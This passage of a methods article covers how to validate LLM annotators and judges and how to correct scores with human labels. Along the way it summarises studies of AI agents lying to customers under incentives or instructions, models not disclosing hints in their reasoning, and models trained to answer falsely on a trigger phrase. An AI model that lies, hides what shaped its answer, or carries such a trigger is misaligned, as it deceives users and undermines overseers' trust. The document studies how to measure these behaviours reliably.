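The keyword total of 74.4% is less certain than the other two totals, because the paper's breakdown of the keyword results by type of hint implies an overall rate of about 82%. The other two methods' figures add up correctly. The keyword and panel methods aren't independent checks on each other, because the panel reviewed only cases in which the keyword program had found no match. Even if the 74.4% total is right, the keyword program produced about nine in ten of the panel method's positive labels.

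The choice of classifier also changes which hints models appear not to acknowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, reports that with Claude as the classifier, models were least likely to acknowledge reminders of their own earlier answers (35.5%) and suggestions from someone such as a professor (53.9%). By the panel method, they acknowledged those suggestions 97.3% of the time, more than any other type of hint. The two methods therefore support opposite conclusions about whether models disclose this kind of influence.

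Comparisons across papers are even riskier. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, far below both 74.8% and 94.8%. The prompts and the model version also differed, so the classifier may explain only part of that gap.

### Different definitions and labelling errors

Two annotators can disagree because one of them is wrong or because they are labelling different things. In one pattern Young describes, a model's reasoning mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem, and then presents B as the model's own conclusion. The keyword program counts this as an acknowledgement of the hint, and Claude doesn't. Both labels can be right, because the program checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude judges whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

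Young attributes the gap between the classifiers to this difference in definition rather than to measurement error. The detailed counts support this explanation for some types of hint but not for others.

| Type of hint | Both count it as acknowledged | Panel method only | Claude only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion from a person | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 |
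| All five types | 6,439 | 2,046 | 722 | 1,069 |

Reasoning that gives the hint as a reason must also refer to it in some way, so the "Claude only" column would be almost empty if both methods applied their definitions perfectly. The column is almost empty for suggestions from a person, which fits the explanation about definitions, but it contains 297 cases for metadata hints. In one example, the reasoning describes an answer as fitting "the expected format", which Claude labelled as an implicit reference to the hint and the keyword program did not flag. Either the panel method failed to recognise a mention or Claude mistook an ordinary phrase for one. The column contains 722 cases across all the hints, and in most of them at least one method has probably made a mistake.

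Two methods can also label many cases differently and still produce similar overall rates. For one type of hint, which Young calls "grader", the two methods' overall rates were only 2.9 points apart, but the methods disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%). Most of the disagreements cancelled out, so a team that compared only the overall rates would have concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered.

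The study can't show how many of the 2,046 "panel method only" cases come from the definition and how many from errors, because the two methods differ in both their question and their models. It also has no human labels. To separate the causes, a team could put both questions to both annotators:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning mention the hint? | Label | Label |
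| Does the reasoning give the hint as a reason for the answer? | Label | Label |

Differences down a column come mainly from the definition, while differences along a row mean that the annotators read the same question differently or one of them made a mistake. A Werewolf team can make the same comparison with "Does A voice suspicion of B?" and "Does A believe that B is a wolf?"

Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of one figure. This is sensible when several definitions are defensible. But the range covers only the classifiers someone tried, and the true rate under any one definition may lie outside it.

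### Changing the judge in studies of deception

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether models lie when they act as customer-service agents. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew what a customer was owed. They then gave it a business reason to refuse and in some runs told it to lie. GPT-5.1 judged the dialogues.

To choose that judge, two people labelled 60 dialogues without seeing any model's labels. A candidate had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with their agreed labels on each of two sets of 30, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Two of the five candidates, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed. Sets of 30 are small for this purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with a kappa of 0.64 on one set but agreed perfectly with the people on the other.

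The researchers then regraded stored dialogues from three open-weight models with all four alternative judges, including those that had failed. Keeping the dialogues fixed mattered because just rerunning the agents had changed the rate of lying by an average of nine points per model and type of business when the agents had an incentive but no instruction to lie.

| Alternative judge | Met the human-agreement criterion | Average difference from GPT-5.1 in the rate of lying | Average difference in how often customers caught a lie |
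|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 6.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 3.4 points | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 6.4 points | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 4.6 points | 27.1 points |

The main comparisons held with every judge: agents lied more when told to than when they only had an incentive, and lies succeeded more often with customers who trusted the agent. The rates themselves depended more on the judge, and one rate of lying changed by 20 points. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.1 gave fairly similar results for how often agents lied but very different results for how often customers noticed, so whether one judge can adequately replace another can depend on the measure.

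Part of Haiku's difference came from the software counting output it couldn't read as "no lie", rather than from Haiku's judgement. Without those cases, Haiku's average difference in the rate of lying fell to 5.4 points. A Werewolf team should also count unreadable answers separately instead of turning them into "does not suspect".

The differences that remained after regrading were also large. Across all eighteen models in the study, the average rate of lying was about 25% with an incentive and 69% with an instruction. The regrading doesn't show whether the ranking of the eighteen models would stay the same with a different judge, and it left out the GPT models, which a GPT judge might favour. GPT-5.1 labelled none of GPT-5.5's answers as lies. That may well be correct, since Claude Opus 4.8 also had almost none, but a judge from another family should check it.

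Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, looked for such favouritism directly. Their models played Among Us, a game in which impostors try to kill the other players without being identified. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models they evaluated, also labelled the impostors' deceptive acts, such as inventing an alibi or pretending to do a task. On 48 logs of games played by GPT-4.1 mini, its labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.709, compared with 0.623 on logs from its own games. Ahn and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of an advantage for the labeller's own family.

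The second figure comes from only two logs, and all five judges they tried had a lower kappa on those logs:

| Judge | GPT-4.1 mini's games | Qwen3.6-27B's games | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.086 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.677 | 0.661 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.552 | 0.469 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.440 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.315 | 0.294 |

The Qwen games were probably harder for models to label, so Qwen's lower figure there doesn't rule out some advantage. The two GPT judges' figures fell the most outside the GPT games, which is consistent with a family advantage, but two logs are far too few to establish one. Kappa doesn't show the direction of errors, so a better test of favouritism would compare a judge's missed cases and false alarms for each family.

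*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Nano to decide whether models' answers were deceptive, then gave 600 of them to three more judges with the same instructions. The two strongest judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. GPT-5 Nano's kappa was 0.60 with Luna and 0.63 with Sonnet, but only 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The sample contained about 300 answers that GPT-5 Nano had flagged. Judging by the published agreement figures, Sonnet flagged about 280, Luna about 270 and Gemini only about 150. Changing the judge could therefore halve the measured rate of deception, even with the same written definition. Asad and colleagues warn that agreement between judges isn't accuracy, because these answers have no known true label. Luna and Sonnet may be right where Gemini is wrong, or they may share a tendency to flag answers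 that aren't deceptive.

### Agreement among several models

How strongly agreement among three models supports a label depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each model is right at 80% of moments and there are two possible labels. If their errors are independent, all three are right at 51.2% of moments and all three are wrong at 0.8%, so a unanimous label is correct about 98% of the time.

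Now suppose a tenth of the moments are bluffs that fool all three annotators. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, and their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Bluffs that fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Moments with a unanimous label | 52% | 73% |
| Unanimous labels that are correct | 98% | 86% |

The shared errors make unanimous labels more common and less accurate. A team that tracked only the agreement rate would think its labels had improved. A fourth annotator won't help with the bluffs if it mislabels them too.

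Disagreement between annotators is more informative than agreement, because it proves that at least one of them is wrong or that they are using different definitions. Swapping annotators is therefore better for finding problems than for confirming that labels are correct.

### Planted cases

A team can also test an annotator on cases it built itself, where it already knows the correct label. In Werewolf, the team might take a log in which villager A sincerely accuses B and make a second version in which A and B are both wolves. A's words stay the same, but the correct label changes from "suspects" to "does not suspect". An annotator that answers "suspects" both times has not accounted for what A knows. The team can build as many rare cases as it needs, which helps when the logs contain little real suspicion.

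The customer-service benchmark, KnownLieBench, has some of this protection. In 48 of its 112 cases, a written rule establishes that the company is right to refuse the customer, so a judge that treats every refusal as a lie would be wrong on them. The benchmark also includes runs in which the agent has no reason to lie. For every model in the published comparison, the judge reported lies in at most 2.1% of those runs, so it can't have raised false alarms in more than that. It may raise more when agents have an incentive to lie, because they are more evasive in those runs and honest answers are harder to recognise.

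An annotator's accuracy on planted cases can overstate its accuracy on ordinary games, because a staged bluff may be more obvious than a real one. A study of transcript scanners, models that search logs for particular kinds of behaviour, found that planted cases were less realistic.

How a team plants the test cases can also decide the result. Asad and colleagues tested whether low reported belief in its own answer is a sign that a model is being deceptive. This signal scored 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on some sets of answers that they had told models to falsify. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. The questions had recorded answers, so the false responses could be identified. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, which weakened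 the signal. A team that had tested only the instructed falsehoods would have been much too confident in the signal.

Some circularity remains if a language model writes the planted cases. That model may express suspicion in the ways that related models recognise most easily, and an annotator from the same family will then do well. Cases written by people avoid this, but they still reflect the team's idea of what suspicion looks like. A script can also fix a player's role or knowledge more firmly than a belief, because a model player told to suspect B may not do so.

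### Rebuilding a passage from its labels

Hansen's reconstruction test checks whether a model can rebuild a passage from its labels. The reasoning is that labels capturing what matters in a passage should allow a closer reconstruction than labels that miss it. The test needs no human labels, because the original passage serves as the reference.

A single "suspects" label contains far too little information to rebuild a turn of Werewolf. The test suits richer sets of labels, such as whom each player suspects, how strongly, and what each speaker is trying to achieve. A team could compare reconstructions from a passage's real labels with reconstructions from labels taken from other passages. If the real labels don't produce better reconstructions, they probably contain little information about the passage.

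Success is harder to interpret when the labels describe hidden states. Suppose wolf A says of an ally, "I think B is a wolf." Given the wrong label, "A suspects B", a model would write an accusation much like the original, but given the correct label, "A does not suspect B", it might write something friendly. The test would then favour the wrong label, because it rewards information about what A said even when that conflicts with what A believed.

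The model that rebuilds the passage can also introduce circularity. If it is the annotator or a closely related model, it may recover the passage through labelling patterns they share, while a person might learn much less from the same labels. Using an unrelated model reduces this risk. If another model judges how closely the rebuilt passage matches the original, the team has to check that model's judgements too.

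## Correcting scores with a small set of human labels

A team can use a few hundred blind human labels to measure how often an annotator model errs and to correct the figures calculated from the model's output. Because this correction assumes the human labels are right, the corrected figures will still be wrong if the same bluffs mislead both the human labelers and the annotator model.

### How common a state is

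Suppose a team wants to know how often players suspect each other. The share of moments that the annotator model marks "suspects" is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If θ is the true rate, then:

share marked = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

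θ = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A human reader and the annotator model both labelled the same 100 moments. The model marked 32% of them, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 86%. The corrected rate is (0.32 + 0.857 − 1) / (0.733 + 0.857 − 1) = 0.177 / 0.590, or 30%. This matches the human's rate because the error rates come from the same 100 moments. The formula becomes useful for moments that no human has labelled. If the model marks 25% of another 10,000 moments, the corrected rate is 18%.

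The corrected estimate of 18% is right only if the model makes errors at the same rates in both sets. Suppose the 100 moments came from novice games and the 10,000 from expert games, where players hide their suspicions better and the model finds only half of them. The model would then also mark 25% if the true rate were 30%, and the correction would have moved the estimate further from the truth, from 25% to 18%.

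The formula also becomes unreliable when the annotator is nearly uninformative. With a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 70%, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point change in the share marked "suspects" moves the corrected rate by 20 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the model marks "suspects" equally often whether or not there is suspicion, and the formula divides by zero.

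Even with a fairly good annotator, the corrected rate can be very noisy. With the 100 human labels above and an unlimited supply of model labels, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error, about half of a 95% margin) is 6.4 points. The plain human rate of 30% has a standard error of only 4.6 points, so the team would do better to ignore the model. The formula makes more sense when the human labels come from games with an unusual amount of suspicion. The rate of suspicion in those games is a poor guide to the rate in other games, but the model's sensitivity and specificity may carry over.

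*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for small samples. Its method estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. For a judge that found 22 of 30 positive cases, sensitivity could range from roughly 63% to 81%. This restriction adds some bias but reduces noise. The researchers also group the items by how confident the judge was and estimate separate error rates for each group, since one pair of rates seldom fits a whole dataset. The grouped version had up to 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tried, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest.

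A team could apply the same formula to an evaluated model's score. Sensitivity would then be the share of the model's right answers that the labels mark as right, and specificity the share of its wrong answers that they mark as wrong. But these rates depend on the evaluated model as well as the annotator. Models A and B, for example, would have different rates because A shares few of the annotator's errors and B shares many.

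| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Score on the annotator's labels | 78% | 86% |
| Right answers marked right | 90% | 97.5% |
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 90% | 60% |

If the team measured the rates on A and applied them to B, it would "correct" B's score from 86% to 95%.

### Correcting an evaluated model's score

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. The team scores the evaluated model on the model-written labels, then uses the human-labelled moments to measure how far off that score is:

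corrected score = score on model labels + (score on human labels − score on model labels, where both exist)

Suppose readers label 200 moments drawn at random from 2,000, which leaves 1,800 with model labels only. The annotator is wrong on 20 of the 200. Model B repeats 16 of those errors, so it matches 172 of the model labels but only 160 of the human ones. The difference is −12 out of 200, or −6 points, so the correction lowers B's score on the other 1,800 moments from 86% to 80%. Model A repeats only three of the errors. It matches 156 model labels and 170 human ones, so its score rises by 7 points, from 78% to 85%, putting A ahead of B.

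The standard error has one part for each sample. For B it is:

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,800 + (0.10 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.023

The corrected score's standard error of 2.3 points has two sources. One is the sampling error in the score on model labels, which is small because there are 1,800 of them. The other is the error in the correction, which depends on how often the human and model labels disagree (0.10) and on the average correction (0.06). The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 2.8 points. Reaching 2.3 points with only human labels would take about 290 of them, so the model labels add about as much precision as 90 more human labels.

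For A, the same calculation gives only about 23 extra labels. The full correction gives the model labels more weight than they deserve, and a tuned version fixes this with a weight λ:

corrected score = score on human labels + λ × (score on model labels, model-only moments − score on model labels, human-labelled moments)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the model labels. The best λ is the covariance between the human-label and model-label marks, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model-label marks, where n is the number of human-labelled moments and N the number with model labels only. This gives 0.53 for A and 0.69 for B.

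| Standard error, in points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Full correction | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Tuned correction | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Extra human labels that the tuned version is worth | 150 | 130 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version has less variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. In the 100-moment example, the standard error is 6.4 points with that correction, 4.2 with the untuned version and 3.7 with the tuned version. For yes/no labels and random samples, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using only these two sets of marks can have a lower variance than the tuned version.

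The correction for B doesn't apply to A, so the team has to estimate a new one for every model it evaluates, including new versions of old models. For labels like those in Werewolf, the team can do this without collecting more human labels. Each human label records whether one player suspected another at a certain moment, so the team can check every model's answers against the same 200 labels. But if a team uses a judge to mark free-text answers, people have to read each new model's answers.

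### Is the reversal real?

A corrected score of 85% for A against 80% for B doesn't show that A is better. Suppose the two models give different answers at 580 of the 2,000 moments, and A is right at 340 of those and B at 240. A's lead is then 100 moments, or five points. With 200 randomly drawn human labels alone, the standard error of the lead is 3.8 points. Tuned correction reduces it to 3.3, but the 95% margin of error is still more than six points, which is larger than A's lead.

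*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a way to plan such comparisons. For two systems tested on the same items, it computes how much their human scores differ on each item and how much their automatic scores differ. If automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels they save is approximately the squared correlation between those differences. For A and B the correlation is about 0.53, so the model labels save about 28% of the human labels. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 human labels with the model labels, compared with about 440 without them.

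Because the correlation is squared, even an annotator that consistently tends to favour the wrong system can reduce the number of human labels needed. A team can choose between annotator models by calculating this saving for each on a pilot sample. The usual agreement figures don't measure the saving, so the annotator with the highest kappa may not save the most labels. Gao and colleagues tested their method on six machine-translation datasets, so the savings they found may not apply to hidden states.

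### How the human-labelled moments were chosen

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled moments to be a random sample of all the moments, and annotations that people chose to make don't meet this requirement. Suppose that readers labelled 200 moments that struck them as clear, and the annotator model also does well on these, making only eight errors. B repeats six of them and A repeats one. The corrections shrink to −2 points for B and +3 for A, giving corrected scores of 84% for B and 81% for A. The team still ranks the models in the wrong order, even though it applied the formula correctly.

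A sample doesn't have to give every moment the same chance, as long as the team knows the chances. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for social scientists who use automated labels in regressions, handles this case. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected value for each item as:

corrected value = g + (S / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label, π is the probability that the item was sent to a human reader, and S is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Items that nobody read keep the prediction. Where a reader disagrees with the prediction, the difference is multiplied by 1/π so that it also represents similar items that nobody read.

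For the earlier sample of 100 "suspects" and 100 "does not" moments, the formula gives the same total as reweighting. Readers saw half of the first group and one in 18 of the second, so each of the 20 rejected labels counts twice and each of the four missed cases counts 18 times. The corrected total is 200 − 40 + 72 = 232.

The prediction g can be the annotator model's label. In design-based supervised learning, g usually comes from a small statistical model that the team fits to the human labels, with the annotator model's label and other facts about the item, such as whether a novice was speaking, as inputs. The team fits this model on some of the human-labelled items and applies it to the others, so that its predictions don't look more accurate than they are.

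None of this works if π, the chance that a moment gets a label, is unknown. For example, if players labelled moments by pressing a button whenever they felt suspicious, the team doesn't know how likely a mild suspicion was to produce a press, so it has no π to divide by. The team could estimate π from features such as message length, but that assumes nothing else about the moment affected the player's decision. Moments that players would never mark have a π of zero, and no weighting can represent them. The only dependable remedy is to draw a new random sample of moments and ask players about them.

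Wang and Li also found that keeping only the annotator's final label discards information. An annotator that assigns "suspects" a probability of 55% gives the same label as one that assigns it 99%, but is much more likely to be wrong. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category on three datasets covering opinion in news, hate speech and protest events. Using those probabilities instead of the most likely label in a correction like prediction-powered inference reduced the typical error in regression coefficients by 3% to 21%. With design-based supervised learning, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%.

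Their results also show that removing bias can increase the overall error. On the protest data, the typical error was 3.4 to 4.1 points without any correction and 4.1 to 5.4 points with it, apparently because the correction added more noise than the bias it removed. On the news data, every learned correction for Qwen had smaller errors than the uncorrected estimates, which were off by as much as 16.8 points. A team needs human labels to tell which of these situations it is in.

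### False findings from uncorrected labels

Researchers often use model-written labels to test whether two groups differ, but labelling errors can create a difference where none exists. Suppose players suspect each other at 30% of moments in both novice and expert games. The annotator detects 73% of the suspicion in novice games but only 50% in expert games, and it wrongly marks about 14% of the other moments in both. It therefore marks suspicion at 32% of novice moments and 25% of expert moments. With 1,000 moments of each kind, a standard test would give a p-value below 0.001 for this false difference. Adding more model labels would lower the p-value without correcting the error.

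Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They call this "LLM hacking". They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that the full set of human labels supported.

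The largest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, so someone who wanted a significant result could nearly always get it. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so careful wording offers little protection.

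Baumann and colleagues then compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels.

| Use of the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Human and model labels together, without correction | False positives for 30% to 40% of hypotheses with no effect |
| 100 human labels alone | False positives for about 10% |
| Human and model labels together, with correction | False positives near the intended 5%, but up to 60 percentage points more missed effects |
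| 1,000 human labels alone | Wrong conclusions of any kind for about 20% |

Correcting the scores increases missed effects because it widens the margins of error. An uncorrected test treats thousands of model labels as error-free, so its margins are far too narrow. A corrected test has margins that reflect the few hundred human labels behind it, so it no longer detects some smaller effects. The overall risk averages false positives with missed and reversed effects, so a method that reduces false positives but misses more effects may not lower it. Human labels alone avoid the model annotator's bias without the extra uncertainty of estimating a correction, which helps explain why they balanced false positives and missed effects so well.

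This is good evidence against using uncorrected labels, but it doesn't settle whether a corrected analysis is worse than a purely human one. In theory, the tuned correction has no more variance than human labels alone when samples are large. Wang and Li's learned corrections that used probabilities also beat human labels alone in all nine of their comparisons. Wang and Li had newer models and measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues counted verdicts on either side of a significance threshold. That count is sensitive to borderline cases, and the error rate was nearly 70% close to the threshold. Baumann and colleagues had also removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, so real projects may face greater risks. Someone with a limited budget should calculate both estimates and compare their margins of error.

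### How many human labels a correction can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that model labels, though cheap, can replace at most half of a team's human labels without losing precision when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to any unbiased correction that uses a random sample of human labels, however many model labels the team adds.

Suppose a new model answers 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and an annotator answers 900 correctly, with independent errors. The annotator would mark 45 of the new model's 50 wrong answers as wrong, but it would also mark 95 right answers as wrong. Only about a third of the answers marked as wrong would actually be wrong.

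If the annotator makes at least as many errors as the evaluated model, at most half of the answers it flags as wrong are actually wrong. Suppose the model gives e wrong answers, and the annotator flags x of them, along with y right answers. The annotator's errors are the e − x wrong answers it missed plus the y right answers it flagged. If that total is at least e, then y is at least x, so there are at least as many false flags as correct ones.

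The correlation ρ between the human and model marks determines how much the model labels help. With e and f now standing for the shares of answers that are wrong and flagged:

ρ² = (share of flags that are correct − e) / (1 − e) × (share of wrong answers flagged − f) / (1 − f)

If flags are at least somewhat informative, the first fraction can't exceed the share of flags that are correct, which is at most one half. The second can't exceed 1, so ρ² is at most one half. With unlimited model labels, the tuned correction reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times what human labels alone would give, so it can at most halve the variance. That is equivalent to doubling the sample, hence the factor of two. The full proof also covers labels that flag right answers more often than wrong ones, provided the judge's marks agree with the human ones at least half the time.

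The real gain is often smaller. In the example with independent errors, ρ² is 0.25, and 200 human labels combined with the model labels give the same precision as about 267 human labels alone. If the annotator instead repeats all 50 of the new model's errors, ρ² is almost zero, and the model labels improve precision less than one extra human label would. The uncorrected score of 95% happens to be exactly right in that case, but the team can only find this out by estimating the correction, which takes as many human labels as estimating the score directly.

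Dorner and colleagues checked their limit on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With yes/no marks, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting a judge report the probability that an answer was right always helped. It raised the gain slightly above two for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but not for models close to the judge's level.

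The limit rises as the annotator becomes more accurate than the evaluated model. If the annotator makes half as many errors, the maximum gain is four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the maximum is twenty. An annotator might have this advantage if it sees more of a Werewolf game than the evaluated model does. But people usually want an evaluation most when a new model comes out, and the new model may be better than the annotator that labelled the dataset, in which case human labels remain the main expense.

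### When bias can't be estimated at all

For the rate of suspicion, the model labels alone are not enough to work out the annotator's bias, so the cost of human labels can't be avoided. If the model marks 32% of moments, the true rate could be 32% with no errors, 30% with the error rates in the 100-moment example, or 10% with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 76%. More model labels would make the 32% more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these possibilities.

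The same difficulty can be harder to notice in a more complex statistical model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare pairs of answers and may prefer longer, more elaborate ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Suppose we try to correct for this preference with a model that gives each answer a quality score, adds a term for elaboration, and estimates both from the judge's verdicts. If we raise the quality score of every elaborate answer by one and lower the elaboration term by one, the model predicts exactly the same verdicts, so we can't tell from any number of verdicts which version is right. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate quality from the preference for elaboration.

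Software will still produce a result because it adds an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Correcting scores under that assumption helped five cheap judges choose the best answers, but it did harm on datasets where longer answers were better.

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to collect a few trusted human labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule led to no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, though the sample is only large enough to show that the true rate is 6% or less. The second is to show the judge the same content in a short and an elaborate version. Since the quality is the same, any change in the verdict comes from the presentation.

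A Werewolf annotator could have a similar bias towards talkative players. If it marks more suspicion in their turns, those players may really express more suspicion, or the annotator may mistake talk for suspicion. To find out which, the team could ask people to label some turns by talkative and quiet players, or have the annotator label both a short message and a longer version that adds no new doubts.

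### Choosing which moments people label

Random sampling uses many human labels on moments where the annotator is almost certainly right. Suppose readers would reject 2% of the labels at 1,500 easy moments and 30% at 500 hard ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 150 easy moments and 50 hard ones. The best allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for the easy moments and √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.46 for the hard ones, so the sample should contain 96 easy moments and 104 hard ones. This reduces the standard error of the correction from 1.8 to 1.6 points, about as much as adding 80 labels to the random sample would.

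In practice the team doesn't know those percentages in advance. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate them as human labels come in. Their method starts with a random sample, then sends each item to a human with a probability proportional to how uncertain its human label seems, given the models' outputs and the human labels so far. Every item keeps some minimum chance of being sent, and the estimate weights each human label by one over the probability that its item was sent.

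The method also lets a team check the results after each label and stop once they are precise enough. With ordinary margins of error, someone who keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment will report false findings too often. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, while the best alternative needed about 1,100.

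Those choices suit estimates of a single average. For comparing two evaluated models, the most useful moments to label are those where their answers differ. At any other moment both are right or both are wrong, so a human label there can't change the gap between them. A and B differ at 580 of their 2,000 moments, which the team can count without any human labels. If readers label 200 of those 580, the standard error of A's five-point lead is 2.0 points, compared with 3.8 for 200 moments from the whole dataset. This gain is much larger than any from the annotator's labels, and it doesn't contradict the limit Dorner and colleagues proved, which applies to uniform random samples.

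But labels from those 580 moments alone don't show how accurate either model is overall. To measure that, a team also needs some labels from the other 1,420 moments. The method also saves less labeling when a team evaluates ten models instead of two, because at least two of the ten will disagree in most moments.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the team can afford 400 blind human labels for the 2,000 moments.

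1. **Decide which figure matters most.** If it is the gap between A and B, most of the labels should come from moments where they differ. If it is the rate of suspicion, they should come from moments where the annotator is unsure, with enough "does not suspect" labels to find missed cases.
2. **Run a small random pilot.** Around 50 labels, taken from different games, will expose unclear definitions and give a rough idea of how well the annotator's marks correlate with the human ones for each evaluated model. If the correlation is close to zero, the team can stop paying for model labels.
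3. **Fix the sampling probabilities and record them.** Every moment needs some chance of selection, even where the annotator seems certain. The team should draw the moments by computer, because readers who pick their own will avoid the confusing ones.
4. **Correct each evaluated model separately.** The team should weight each human label by one over its probability, use the tuned correction, and calculate the margins by resampling whole games, since errors within a game tend to go together.
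5. **Calculate the same figures from the human labels alone.** If the corrected margin is no narrower, the simpler estimate is the better one to publish.
6. **Stop at the planned number.** Stopping early because A has just pulled ahead is only acceptable with a method designed for it.

For A and B, one reasonable split is 250 labels where the models differ and 150 where they agree. Even before the team adds any model labels, this does better than 400 labels at random:

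| Standard error, in points | 400 at random | 250 where A and B differ, 150 where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| A's accuracy | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| B's accuracy | 2.0 | 1.5 |

With the random sample, the 95% margin of error on A's five-point lead is 5.3 points, so B could still be the better model. The split sample reduces the margin to 3.6 points, so the team can report that A is better.
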